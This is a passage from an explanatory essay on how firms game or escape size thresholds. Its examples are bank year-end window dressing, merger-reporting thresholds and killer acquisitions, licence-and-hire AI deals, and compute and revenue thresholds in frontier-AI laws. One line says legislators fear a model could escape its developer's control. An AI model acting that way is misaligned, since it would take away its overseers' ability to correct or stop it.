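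Using more measures does not guarantee a better proxy. The current formula for the funding category is 350 times a bank's short-term wholesale funding divided by its risk-weighted assets. A bank with $200 billion of this funding and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets gets 70 points. If its risk-weighted assets grow to $1.25 trillion and its funding stays the same, its score in this category falls to 56, even though the bank has become larger or riskier. The Fed proposes to stop dividing by risk-weighted assets.

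### Shrinking for 31 December

Nine of the 12 indicators record a bank's position on a single day, 31 December. A bank can let some derivative contracts expire in December, or lend less to other financial firms for a few days, and rebuild the business in January. Regulators call this form of restructuring window dressing. Some British banks may have done much the same around the corset's monthly reporting date.

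The Fed cites several studies that found lower figures at year end among American and foreign G-SIBs. One of them, Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), found that American G-SIBs cut the face value of their privately traded derivatives at year end by more than other banks did. The comparison matters because banks may also shrink in late December for ordinary reasons, such as quiet financial markets. Research by the Basel Committee attributed around half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*.

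GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three associations that represent banks and derivatives dealers, replied that the evidence was not robust. But the Fed has also observed that American G-SIBs' second scores cluster near the top of a band, especially at year end. A seasonal lull would lower scores in general, but it would not leave so many just below the point where the surcharge rises.

Window dressing lets banks hold less capital than their activities during the rest of the year would require. It also makes it harder for other firms to borrow when several large banks withdraw from the same market at once. The Fed cites research on such disruptions in the market for short-term loans secured by securities.

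### Averaging over the year

In March 2024 the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* called window dressing "unacceptable" and proposed replacing most year-end figures with averages over the year. It considered averages of daily, month-end and quarter-end values, and favoured daily values.

The frequency makes a large difference. Suppose a bank normally has an indicator of 100 and can cut it to 90 for ten days at a time:

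| What the regulator measures | One dip, at year end | A dip every quarter end | A dip every month end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Average of quarter-end values | 97.5 | 90 | 90 |
| Average of month-end values | 99.2 | 96.7 | 90 |
| Average of daily values | 99.7 | 98.9 | 96.7 |

With daily averages, the bank can bring its indicator down to 90 only by being 10% smaller all year, which actually reduces the activity that worries the regulator. Averaging also avoids a weakness of France's five-year rule, under which one year below 50 employees cancels the previous four.

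The Fed's March 2026 proposal would require G-SIBs to report daily averages for most of the items that are easiest to adjust, including derivatives, tradable securities and links to other financial firms. Averages of month-end values would be enough for items such as hard-to-value assets, which banks cannot sell quickly and which would be expensive to measure every day. SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), a letter from industry associations, asked for averages of month-end values for derivatives too. Banks could then still reduce their derivatives at the end of each month, although doing so twelve times a year would cost more than doing so once. American G-SIBs already calculate their short-term wholesale funding every business day, so daily averaging is feasible for some items.

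Banks below the G-SIB threshold would use the average of four quarter-end values. The Fed argues that they have less reason to manage their figures and less capacity to report daily averages. That is true of most of them, but a bank that would otherwise score 132, just above the threshold, could avoid becoming a G-SIB by shrinking slightly at the end of each quarter.

The proposal would also make the notches smaller. The second score's bands would shrink from 100 points to 20, and the surcharge would rise by 0.1 percentage points at each step. The bank that cut its score from 632 to 629 would save $1 billion of capital instead of $5 billion. With five times as many steps, more banks would be close to one, but each would gain less by dropping below it.

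The international change has moved slowly, and the Basel Committee still used year-end data in its November 2025 assessment. In the United States, Bowman said on 1 December 2026 that the Fed expected to finish the surcharge rule shortly, but gave no date. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that bankers expected it alongside a wider set of capital rules due before the end of the year, and no longer expected major changes to the text. Until the new rule takes effect, most of an American G-SIB's indicators still depend on its position on 31 December.

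## Size thresholds for reporting mergers

In most American industries, companies have to report a merger only if its value exceeds a threshold, though regulators review bank mergers of any size. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies above the threshold must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and, according to Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February*, usually wait 30 days before completing the deal. Congress wanted the agencies to see harmful mergers in advance because they are hard to undo. After El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in a market, for example, the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

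The reporting threshold for deals in 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced* (2026), and it changes each year with national income. For deals between that figure and $535.5 million, the companies have to report only if one has at least $26.8 million in sales or assets and the other has roughly ten times as much. Above $535.5 million, the companies' size no longer matters.

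In small markets, a deal's value is a poor proxy for the harm it might do to competition. Kidney patients need dialysis several times a week, so they go to a clinic nearby. If a town has two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each and one buys the other, the buyer has a local monopoly, but the purchase is worth only about 3% of the reporting threshold.

Crossing the threshold also affects some deals more than others. Companies in a harmless merger pay a fee, do some legal work and wait a month, while a merger between close rivals may not go ahead at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that a buyer expects to gain $40 million from ending competition with its target and thinks there is a 50% chance the agencies would block the deal if it were reported. The buyer would give up as much as $20 million to avoid reporting. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to stay below the threshold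 when their merger is one the agencies most need to review.

### Raising the threshold in 2001

In February 2001 the main threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to study what happens when mergers no longer have to be reported. He compared "newly exempt" mergers, which companies had to report only before 2001, with "never exempt" ones, which were large enough to need reporting throughout. These yearly averages come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018):

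| | Newly exempt, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt, 2002–2011 | Never exempt, 1994–2000 | Never exempt, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |

The agencies could still investigate an unreported merger, but they rarely did. (The investigation figures for newly exempt mergers are partly estimates, because Wollmann had to assume that the FTC looked into as many unreported deals as the Justice Department.)

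Both newly exempt and never-exempt mergers became rarer after the boom of the late 1990s, so Wollmann could not tell from the totals whether companies responded to the new threshold. He therefore separated mergers within one industry from all others. Mergers within an industry became much more common relative to other mergers among newly exempt deals, but not among never-exempt ones. He estimates that the change led to 324 additional mergers between competitors each year, involving companies with about $53 billion in revenue over ten years.

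This double comparison rules out several innocent explanations. A wave of consolidation across the economy would have increased large mergers too, and savings on paperwork would have encouraged small mergers of every kind. The result also doesn't depend on comparing small deals with enormous ones, since the relative increase was still about 21% when Wollmann left out deals above $150 million. When he left out software companies, it was about 25%.

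Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but objects that the data don't show they did harm. Wollmann identified competitors by official industry codes, which are usually far broader than the markets companies compete in. In 52 of 80 price-fixing cases from the 1970s, the industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market. Some of the additional mergers may also have been harmless, and companies had previously avoided them because they feared a mistaken challenge. Wollmann acknowledged that his findings could not settle where the threshold should be.

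His later work on dialysis, summarised in *How to Get Away with Merger*, largely answers this objection. About 4,000 American dialysis clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and only around half of these changes were reportable. Wollmann calculated how much each change would concentrate the local market. The FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in nearly 90% of the reportable purchases that would have created a highly concentrated market, but in almost none of the exempt ones, even when they created a monopoly.

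Medicare, the public health insurer, sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete on quality. After purchases that were exempt from reporting and greatly increased market concentration, patients' survival rate fell from 86% to 84%, and the share hospitalized rose from 64% to 68%. Patients' health had been stable before the purchases, so the buyers do not seem to have picked clinics that were already getting worse.

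Wollmann estimates that making every dialysis merger reportable would have brought benefits of $2.1 billion and cost the agencies $10 million. The cost figure excludes what companies would have spent on the extra reports, but that would add only $200 million even at $100,000 for each of the roughly 2,000 exempt clinics. The result may not apply to industries with national markets, where a small purchase rarely removes a customer's only alternative.

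### Deals priced just below the threshold

The dialysis clinics were cheap enough to fall below the reporting threshold, so this harm did not require anyone to manipulate a price. The act forbids companies to adjust a deal's value to avoid reporting it, and Wollmann found no bunching of dialysis deals below the threshold.

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, did find bunching across the wider economy. They studied 19,886 American deals from 2001 to early 2020 and grouped them into $2.5 million bands. The band just below the threshold held 176 deals, against the 121 they expected from the neighbouring bands. The band just above held 96, against an expected 141.

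Prices tend to be round numbers, which could produce a similar pattern. Wollmann's data contain 293 deals at exactly $50 million, the threshold until 2005, and only 31 in four narrow bands on either side of it. But when Kepler and colleagues repeated their test at 100 false thresholds, they found a weaker break at every one. They found no break when they tested each year's deals against the following year's threshold, or among hotel and property deals, which never need reporting. Since the following year's threshold was also $50 million for the first few years, round numbers are probably not the main explanation.

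The contracts suggest that buyers keep the value down partly through earnouts, which are payments the seller receives later if the business does well. Suppose a buyer pays $125 million now and promises up to $20 million more if sales reach a target. The deal could cost $145 million, but the buyer's board has to estimate the deal's fair value. If the board thinks the promise is worth $8 million, the total is $133 million and the companies don't have to report it. Near the threshold, deals with earnouts were about six percentage points more likely to fall below it than above it.

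Buyers could also offer the target's managers something other than a higher price. In 80% of deals just below the threshold, the target's chief executive kept a job or a financial interest, compared with 68% of deals just above it. Deals just below were also more likely to include insurance for the target's former directors. These terms have ordinary uses, but those uses don't easily explain why all of the terms are more common just below a threshold that changes every year.

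Kepler and colleagues also looked for harm to customers. In the year after a company bought a rival just below the threshold, profit margins across the industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more than after similar purchases just above it. Rivals' share prices also reacted more favourably to the purchases below the threshold. This suggests that investors expected weaker competition, because a merger that only made the buyer more efficient would hardly help its rivals. The direct evidence on shop prices is thin because it comes from comparing just three acquisitions.

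The bunching amounts to 55 additional deals in 19 years, or about three a year, compared with Wollmann's 324 additional mergers between competitors. Pricing deals to stay below the threshold therefore seems to explain only a small part of the mergers that escape reporting, just as splitting firms explained little of the revenue Japan lost to its small-business scheme. But the count of 55 leaves out deals without a published price, which make up about 60% of American mergers.

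Companies may keep a price secret because it is unimportant, or because an announcement could alert the agencies. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, finds signs of the second motive. By 2011, the number of mergers without a published price had increased by nearly 50% relative to the number with one, although the two had moved together before 2001. He worked out some of the missing prices from annual accounts, which state how much cash a company spent on acquisitions. If a company spent $60 million on two acquisitions and announced a price of $25 million for one, the other cost $35 million. Most of the deals with hidden prices cost between $10 million and $100 million, so the original law would have required companies to report them.

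### Buying a rival drug to stop it

A merger can also harm competition before the target has anything to sell. In 2013 the drug company Questcor, which had a monopoly with its drug Acthar, bought the American rights to develop a competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021), named for purchases made to end a rival project, covers more than 16,000 drug projects. Acquired projects were 23.4% less likely to continue in development if they treated the same disease in the same way as one of the buyer's own drugs or projects. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied, or 46 to 63 a year, were killer acquisitions.

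Several more benign reasons for stopping a project do not fit the evidence. The result also held for targets with a single drug, so it does not seem to come from buyers keeping only the best of several. Overlapping projects had not slowed down before the purchase, so buyers do not seem to have been rescuing useful parts of failing companies. Buyers also did not seem to want the technology or the scientists, since they did not use similar molecules in their new projects and only 22% of the targets' inventors ever worked for them.

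Drug start-ups often own so little that the higher of the two reporting thresholds applies, which was $200 million in 2001 and is now $535.5 million. Only overlapping deals bunched just below it. Of the projects bought for up to 5% less than the threshold, 1.8% reached the market and 94.6% were discontinued. For those up to 5% above it, the figures were 9.1% and 83.3%. Cunningham and colleagues found no such gap around a false threshold of $150 million, which suggests that the difference isn't simply due to cheaper projects being worse. The comparison is fragile, however, because the percentages are consistent with a single launch among 56 projects below the threshold.

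Killer acquisitions may also do some good, because the prospect of selling to a large company encourages people to start drug projects. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not conclude that these acquisitions leave society worse off overall.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

In several recent AI deals, the staff were much of what the buyer wanted. A large company paid a start-up for a licence to its technology and hired its leaders and many of its engineers, but did not buy the start-up itself. Microsoft made such a deal with the chatbot maker Inflection in March 2024, and Google made one that August with Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made one in December 2025 with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models.

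National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* gives estimates of $17 billion and $20 billion for the Groq deal, both more than 100 times the reporting threshold. Yet Groq did not file the deal for review, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*. The act covers purchases of shares and assets, but not hiring. American practice treats an exclusive licence as an asset purchase, but not a non-exclusive one, which lets the owner license the same technology to others. Changing the threshold would therefore not affect deals restructured as hiring and non-exclusive licences.

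The companies deny that they avoided merger reporting. Nvidia says Groq remains a separate business and that Nvidia only bought a non-exclusive licence and recruited engineers. Microsoft argued that hiring talented people promotes competition and is not a merger. Character.AI said good models were now available from other developers, so it could concentrate on its product instead of training its own models from scratch.

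Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, wrote that the Groq deal appeared designed "to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". Groq's chief executive and most of its software engineers and hardware designers went to Nvidia, and the price was more than twice investors' last valuation of the whole company, about $7 billion. A competitor could still license Groq's designs, but it would not get the people who know how to improve them. But Groq is still in business. It sells cloud computing and announced in August 2026 that it was raising $350 million.

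The Justice Department began investigating the Groq deal shortly after it was announced and has formally demanded information from Nvidia. Two people cited in The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*, published in September 2026, said that the department had not reached a conclusion, and that it might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal. The FTC's chair said in January 2026 that his agency was examining such deals in general. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was looking into Google's deal with Character.AI.

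The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's licence from Inflection and its hiring of almost the whole team together amounted to a merger that the authority could review. It then cleared the merger because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection's revenue was too low for the EU's thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review it anyway, but they withdrew their requests in September 2024 after a court ruling on another case. The Commission then closed the matter without a decision.

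### Reviewing deals below the threshold

That ruling concerned Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, and its purchase of Grail, a cancer-testing company with no revenue in Europe. In 2021 the Commission had begun encouraging member states to refer deals to it even when the deals fell below national thresholds. It used this policy to review and prohibit the purchase. The EU's highest court held in September 2024 that states could not refer a merger they had no power to review themselves. It reasoned that thresholds exist partly so that companies can easily tell whether they need approval, and from whom.

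Some member states have responded with "call-in" powers, which let an authority demand a review of a particular deal that falls below the usual threshold. Italy used one in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company, to the Commission. The Commission cleared the deal, but Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

A call-in power reduces the benefit of pricing a deal just below the threshold, but it exposes every small deal to some risk of review. A buyer may offer less or insist on a right to withdraw, and a start-up that is running out of money may not survive the delay. A short deadline for calling in a deal limits these problems. American law has no such deadline. The agencies can challenge a merger of any size, even years after its completion, and may then require the buyer to sell or close businesses it has already absorbed.

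The American evidence also suggests that a power to review small deals achieves little if nobody reports them. The agencies had that power throughout Wollmann's study, yet investigations of newly exempt mergers fell by more than 90%. Wollmann favours a short report for small deals, so that the agencies learn of a merger in time without requiring a full filing. Several states, including California, Oregon and New York, have set up notice programmes for health care. A short report would help with dialysis clinics, but it would not cover deals like Groq's unless the law also counted a licence combined with mass hiring as an acquisition.

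## Compute and revenue thresholds in AI law

Laws on the most advanced AI models combine a familiar proxy, a company's revenue, with a newer one, the computing power used to train a model. Legislators measure this "training compute" in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. They care about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack or escape its developer's control. Nobody can observe that before the model exists, but a developer can estimate the training compute in advance. For most language models it is roughly

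FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, 10^25, and below the one in American state laws, 10^26.

### Who the laws cover

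The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which its developer must then assess and reduce. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?*

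California's SB 53 has a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

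New York and Illinois have nearly the same definitions. New York's RAISE Act exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. Illinois's SB 315 closely mirrors the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but adds independent audits of large developers.

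| Law or proposal | Training compute | Size test for the heaviest duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | over 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | none | applies |
| California SB 53 | over 10^26 FLOP | revenue over $500 million | applies since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | over 10^26 FLOP | revenue over $500 million | applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | over 10^26 FLOP | revenue over $500 million | enacted, audits from 2028 |
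| Great American AI Act | over 10^26 FLOP | revenue over $500 million | draft, since split into several bills |
| Anthropic's proposal | over 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research spending over $1 billion a year | draft bill shared with Congress |

Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft with California's two thresholds (Mondaq, *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026). In July, its safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the three state laws. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

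The FRONTIER Act adds a third tier for companies with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Only these companies would have to pay licensed outside organisations to continuously assess their safety plans, according to the newsletter essay *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

### Thresholds that moved before they applied

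SB 53 began with only a compute threshold. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a committee of the state assembly added a revenue threshold of $100 million in July 2025 to avoid overburdening small start-ups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. A later analysis by the Privacy and Consumer Protection committee lists the increase among several changes made to answer the bill's opponents, who included two technology industry groups. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

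A developer with $300 million of revenue and a model above 10^26 FLOP would have had the heaviest duties under the July version, but has the lighter ones under the final law without changing its business. Persuading legislators to raise a threshold achieves the same result as gaming it, and the company does not have to turn away customers to stay below it. The higher threshold may still be sensible, since a safety plan costs a small company a larger share of its income.

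The September changes also removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. California's technology department will instead send the legislature recommendations each year, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model cost more than $5 million to train. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Amendments in March 2026 dropped the distillation provision and adopted California's wording. The three state laws now match so closely that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

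A rough calculation shows that the original provision reached far below the 10^26 FLOP threshold for ordinary models. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so reaching that threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. At the same rate, $5 million buys 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

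Under California's wording, a student model trained with that much compute is not a frontier model. If OpenAI or Google makes one from its own larger model, the company is still a large frontier developer and its safety plan still covers the larger model. The law does not apply to a company that has never trained a large model and makes a student model from somebody else's.

The amendments also removed a requirement that a covered model's training compute cost more than $100 million. That was probably an improvement. Under that requirement, if the price of renting a chip fell from $2 to $1.40 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $98 million, and a new model as powerful as one already covered would have been exempt.

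### What training compute leaves out

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and capability makes serious misuse possible. Developers know how much compute they will use before training starts, can calculate it cheaply and can support the figure with records that outsiders can check. Heim and Koessler would use compute only to identify models that deserve closer examination, and tests would then determine which precautions those models need.

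The AI Act works somewhat like this, because developers can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below it. The American state laws allow neither adjustment, so they don't cover a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP even if tests show that it is dangerous.

DeepSeek-V3, released by a Chinese company in December 2024, is a strong model that falls well below the thresholds. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. R1, which DeepSeek built from it with relatively little further training, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

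Such gaps should widen as developers find more efficient methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if it takes 10^26 FLOP to train a model with a given ability today, it would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years.

Distillation speeds this up for companies that follow the leaders. Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* reports that in July 2026 a White House official said the United States had evidence that the Chinese developer Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. China denies that its developers have used distillation unfairly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind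 American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, since followers also copy published methods and, in some cases, steal secrets.

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which takes more computing power. SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and later fine-tuning, but not for answering questions. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that, on many tasks, using ten to a hundred times more computing power on each answer could make up for cutting training compute by about nine-tenths. Two users of the same model can therefore get quite different abilities from it, depending on how much computing power they use for each answer.

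A fixed compute threshold captures more and more ordinary models over time, even as some capable ones stay below it. No model had reached 10^26 FLOP when the Biden administration chose that figure in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI projections that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Falling computing costs push more models over the threshold, much as rising prices pushed more firms over Britain's frozen VAT threshold.

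A threshold that moves with the leading models would avoid much of this growth. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that only 14 to 16 models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. But such a threshold would stop covering older models as newer ones overtook them, even if the older models could still cause harm.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI developer Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. She noted, for example, that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, an older model with 180 billion. By the formula above, Llama 3 used about a fifth of the compute. Hooker proposed thresholds that adjust over time and combine compute with other measures of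 risk.

Her argument applies mainly to laws that require no further review after the filter. When inspectors review the models that the filter lets through, they can dismiss the harmless ones. Even Heim and Koessler's version can miss models like R1, because nobody examines a model that the filter has excluded.

Other measures have problems too. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists test scores, revenue, number of users, type of use and number of parameters as alternatives to compute. Test scores are closest to what legislators care about, but a developer learns them only after training and can influence them.

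Updating the threshold would help, if anyone has the power to do it. The Commission can change the EU figure without a new law. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned California in 2025 that bills would probably omit an updating mechanism unless the mechanism had determined supporters. Something close to that happened to the attorney general's power in SB 53. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, one early objection to the FRONTIER Act was that an official could move its thresholds to restrict models that anyone can download.

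### What revenue leaves out

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, made the main case against the revenue threshold while SB 53 was before the legislature. He wrote in *More on SB 53* (2025) that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is no safer because a start-up trained it, so the developer's revenue should not matter to legislators who fear powerful models. He thinks the risks are small and the law's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of any size, but his argument holds even if the legislators are right about the risks. The bill's drafters conceded in its findings that smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

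Safe Superintelligence shows that a company can have the money for large training runs without any product revenue. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 to build superhuman AI without selling products along the way. By April 2025 it had nothing on sale but had raised about $3 billion, enough for some 20 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at $140 million each. The size of its models is not public, and it may not have trained one on that scale. If it did, SB 53 would require it to report incidents but not to write a plan for preventing them.

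Revenue can also lag behind what a company is doing. Suppose a developer earns $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027. California's threshold is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, so the heaviest duties would begin only in January 2028, when the developer's models could already have improved a great deal.

How a developer sells its models may also matter, as it did for the taxi operator. If customers pay $600 million for a model through a cloud company that keeps 20%, the developer might record revenue of $600 million or only $480 million. SB 53 refers to "gross revenues", which favours the larger figure but may not settle whether the developer or the cloud company made the sale.

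Chilson also objected that the threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just its revenue from AI. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital groups and retailers. Any of them that trained its own frontier model would immediately have the heaviest duties, but it could avoid them by licensing a model from another company. Chilson expects most to license anyway, because training is expensive. He reads the law as exempting companies that adapt a licensed model, but a reader replied that the compute count includes the original training run, which may make the company adapting the model a frontier developer.

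Splitting a company into subsidiaries does not avoid SB 53's revenue threshold, because the law counts affiliates' revenue together. But a minority investor is usually not an affiliate, so a large company could fund a start-up, let it train the model and then license the result, much as the buyers in licence-and-hire deals obtained technology without buying the company.

Chilson warned of "cliff effects" too, citing the French threshold of 50 employees. The French evidence supports him less than he suggests, because payroll records show that many firms that appeared to stop at 49 employees already had more. An AI developer with $490 million of revenue would also be unlikely to refuse $50 million of new business to avoid publishing a safety plan.

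### Regulating the company

In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, instead of deciding model by model which rules apply. They note that American law often regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. A rule that applies to the whole company would cover a distilled or unreleased model as easily as a giant training run.

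A law that covers only some AI companies needs a way to choose them. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss using spending on AI research as a test, which would cover a rich start-up with no customers. In June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic proposed such a test in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would apply to a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and meets one of two size tests: yearly AI revenue above $500 million, or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The revenue test counts only income from AI, so a supermarket chain that trained a model would not meet it through grocery sales.

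Spending is probably harder to disguise than revenue, since a company pays for chips and researchers whether or not it sells anything. But it could still have a partner own the chips, or record some research as product development. Bank regulators' experience with total assets suggests that even accurately reported spending may be a poor measure of risk. Silicon Valley Bank was dangerous because of who its depositors were, and a company's AI budget likewise gives little idea of how carefully it handles what it builds.

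A threshold based on the company can also miss a small developer with an unusually dangerous model. A second Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper, on state bills, reports that critics made the same complaint about the compute threshold in SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill. They feared it would burden routine development but miss smaller models trained more efficiently.

### Headcount when AI does the work

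Laws often use headcount to spare small firms, and AI laws do the same. Colorado's 2024 AI law excused firms with fewer than 50 full-time employees from some duties when they used AI for important decisions about people. Colorado has since rolled back or narrowed its legislation, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The EU's AI Act gives small and medium-sized firms simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines for some offences.

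The EU defines a small firm as one with fewer than 50 employees and either annual sales or total assets of no more than €10 million. Reuters reported that Safe Superintelligence had ten employees when it raised its first $1 billion in September 2024. A European start-up with the same headcount and funding but no sales could still count as small, unless its investors' stakes disqualified it.

Most firms will not look like that, but AI could bring ordinary ones closer to it. An insurer might have 200 employees who decide 100,000 claims a year. If AI takes over most of the work, 40 employees might handle the same number. The insurer could still harm as many customers as before and may have more money for compliance, yet it would now qualify for an exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees.

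Headcount remains a reasonable measure for rules that exist to benefit staff. A works council's rooms and paid hours are for the employees, and a firm of 40 has fewer people to represent than a larger firm, however much software it uses. Headcount is a poor measure where the law uses it to estimate a firm's resources or its effect on outsiders.

The threshold may also encourage firms to use AI instead of hiring. In the earlier example, where the duties at 50 employees cost €10,000 a year, an owner with 49 employees would choose an AI system over a 50th worker even if the system cost up to €10,000 a year more. This is restructuring, much like using agency staff. No study has yet shown firms doing this to stay below a legal threshold, and such cases would be hard to distinguish from the many in which the AI system is cheaper.

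### The argument over 10^25

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on Congress to require risk assessments and to let the government halt the development of models too powerful to contain (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected the same day to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times more. He argued that the rules would therefore also reach smaller developers with less capable systems, and that large companies would gain an advantage because they could absorb the cost more easily (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

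Anthropic's proposal combines a compute test of 10^25 FLOP with a size test, and Amodei's essay for Anthropic, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, states both conditions together. A start-up with $20 million of revenue and $100 million of research spending could therefore train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and remain exempt. The compute test alone would be open to a strong objection, because a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, which many start-ups could afford.

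Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would probably add few companies. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP with that money, so most developers that pass the spending test are likely to pass either compute threshold. The lower threshold would mainly cover more of the same companies' models, including smaller ones distilled from their largest. Anthropic wants some margin because the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall. If it halves every eight months, a tenfold margin would last a little over two years.

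Sacks could reply that Congress might later drop or lower the size test, and that small companies depend on terms set by the large ones whose models they use. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest, since rules it can easily afford may burden its competitors. Sacks has accused it of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answers that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

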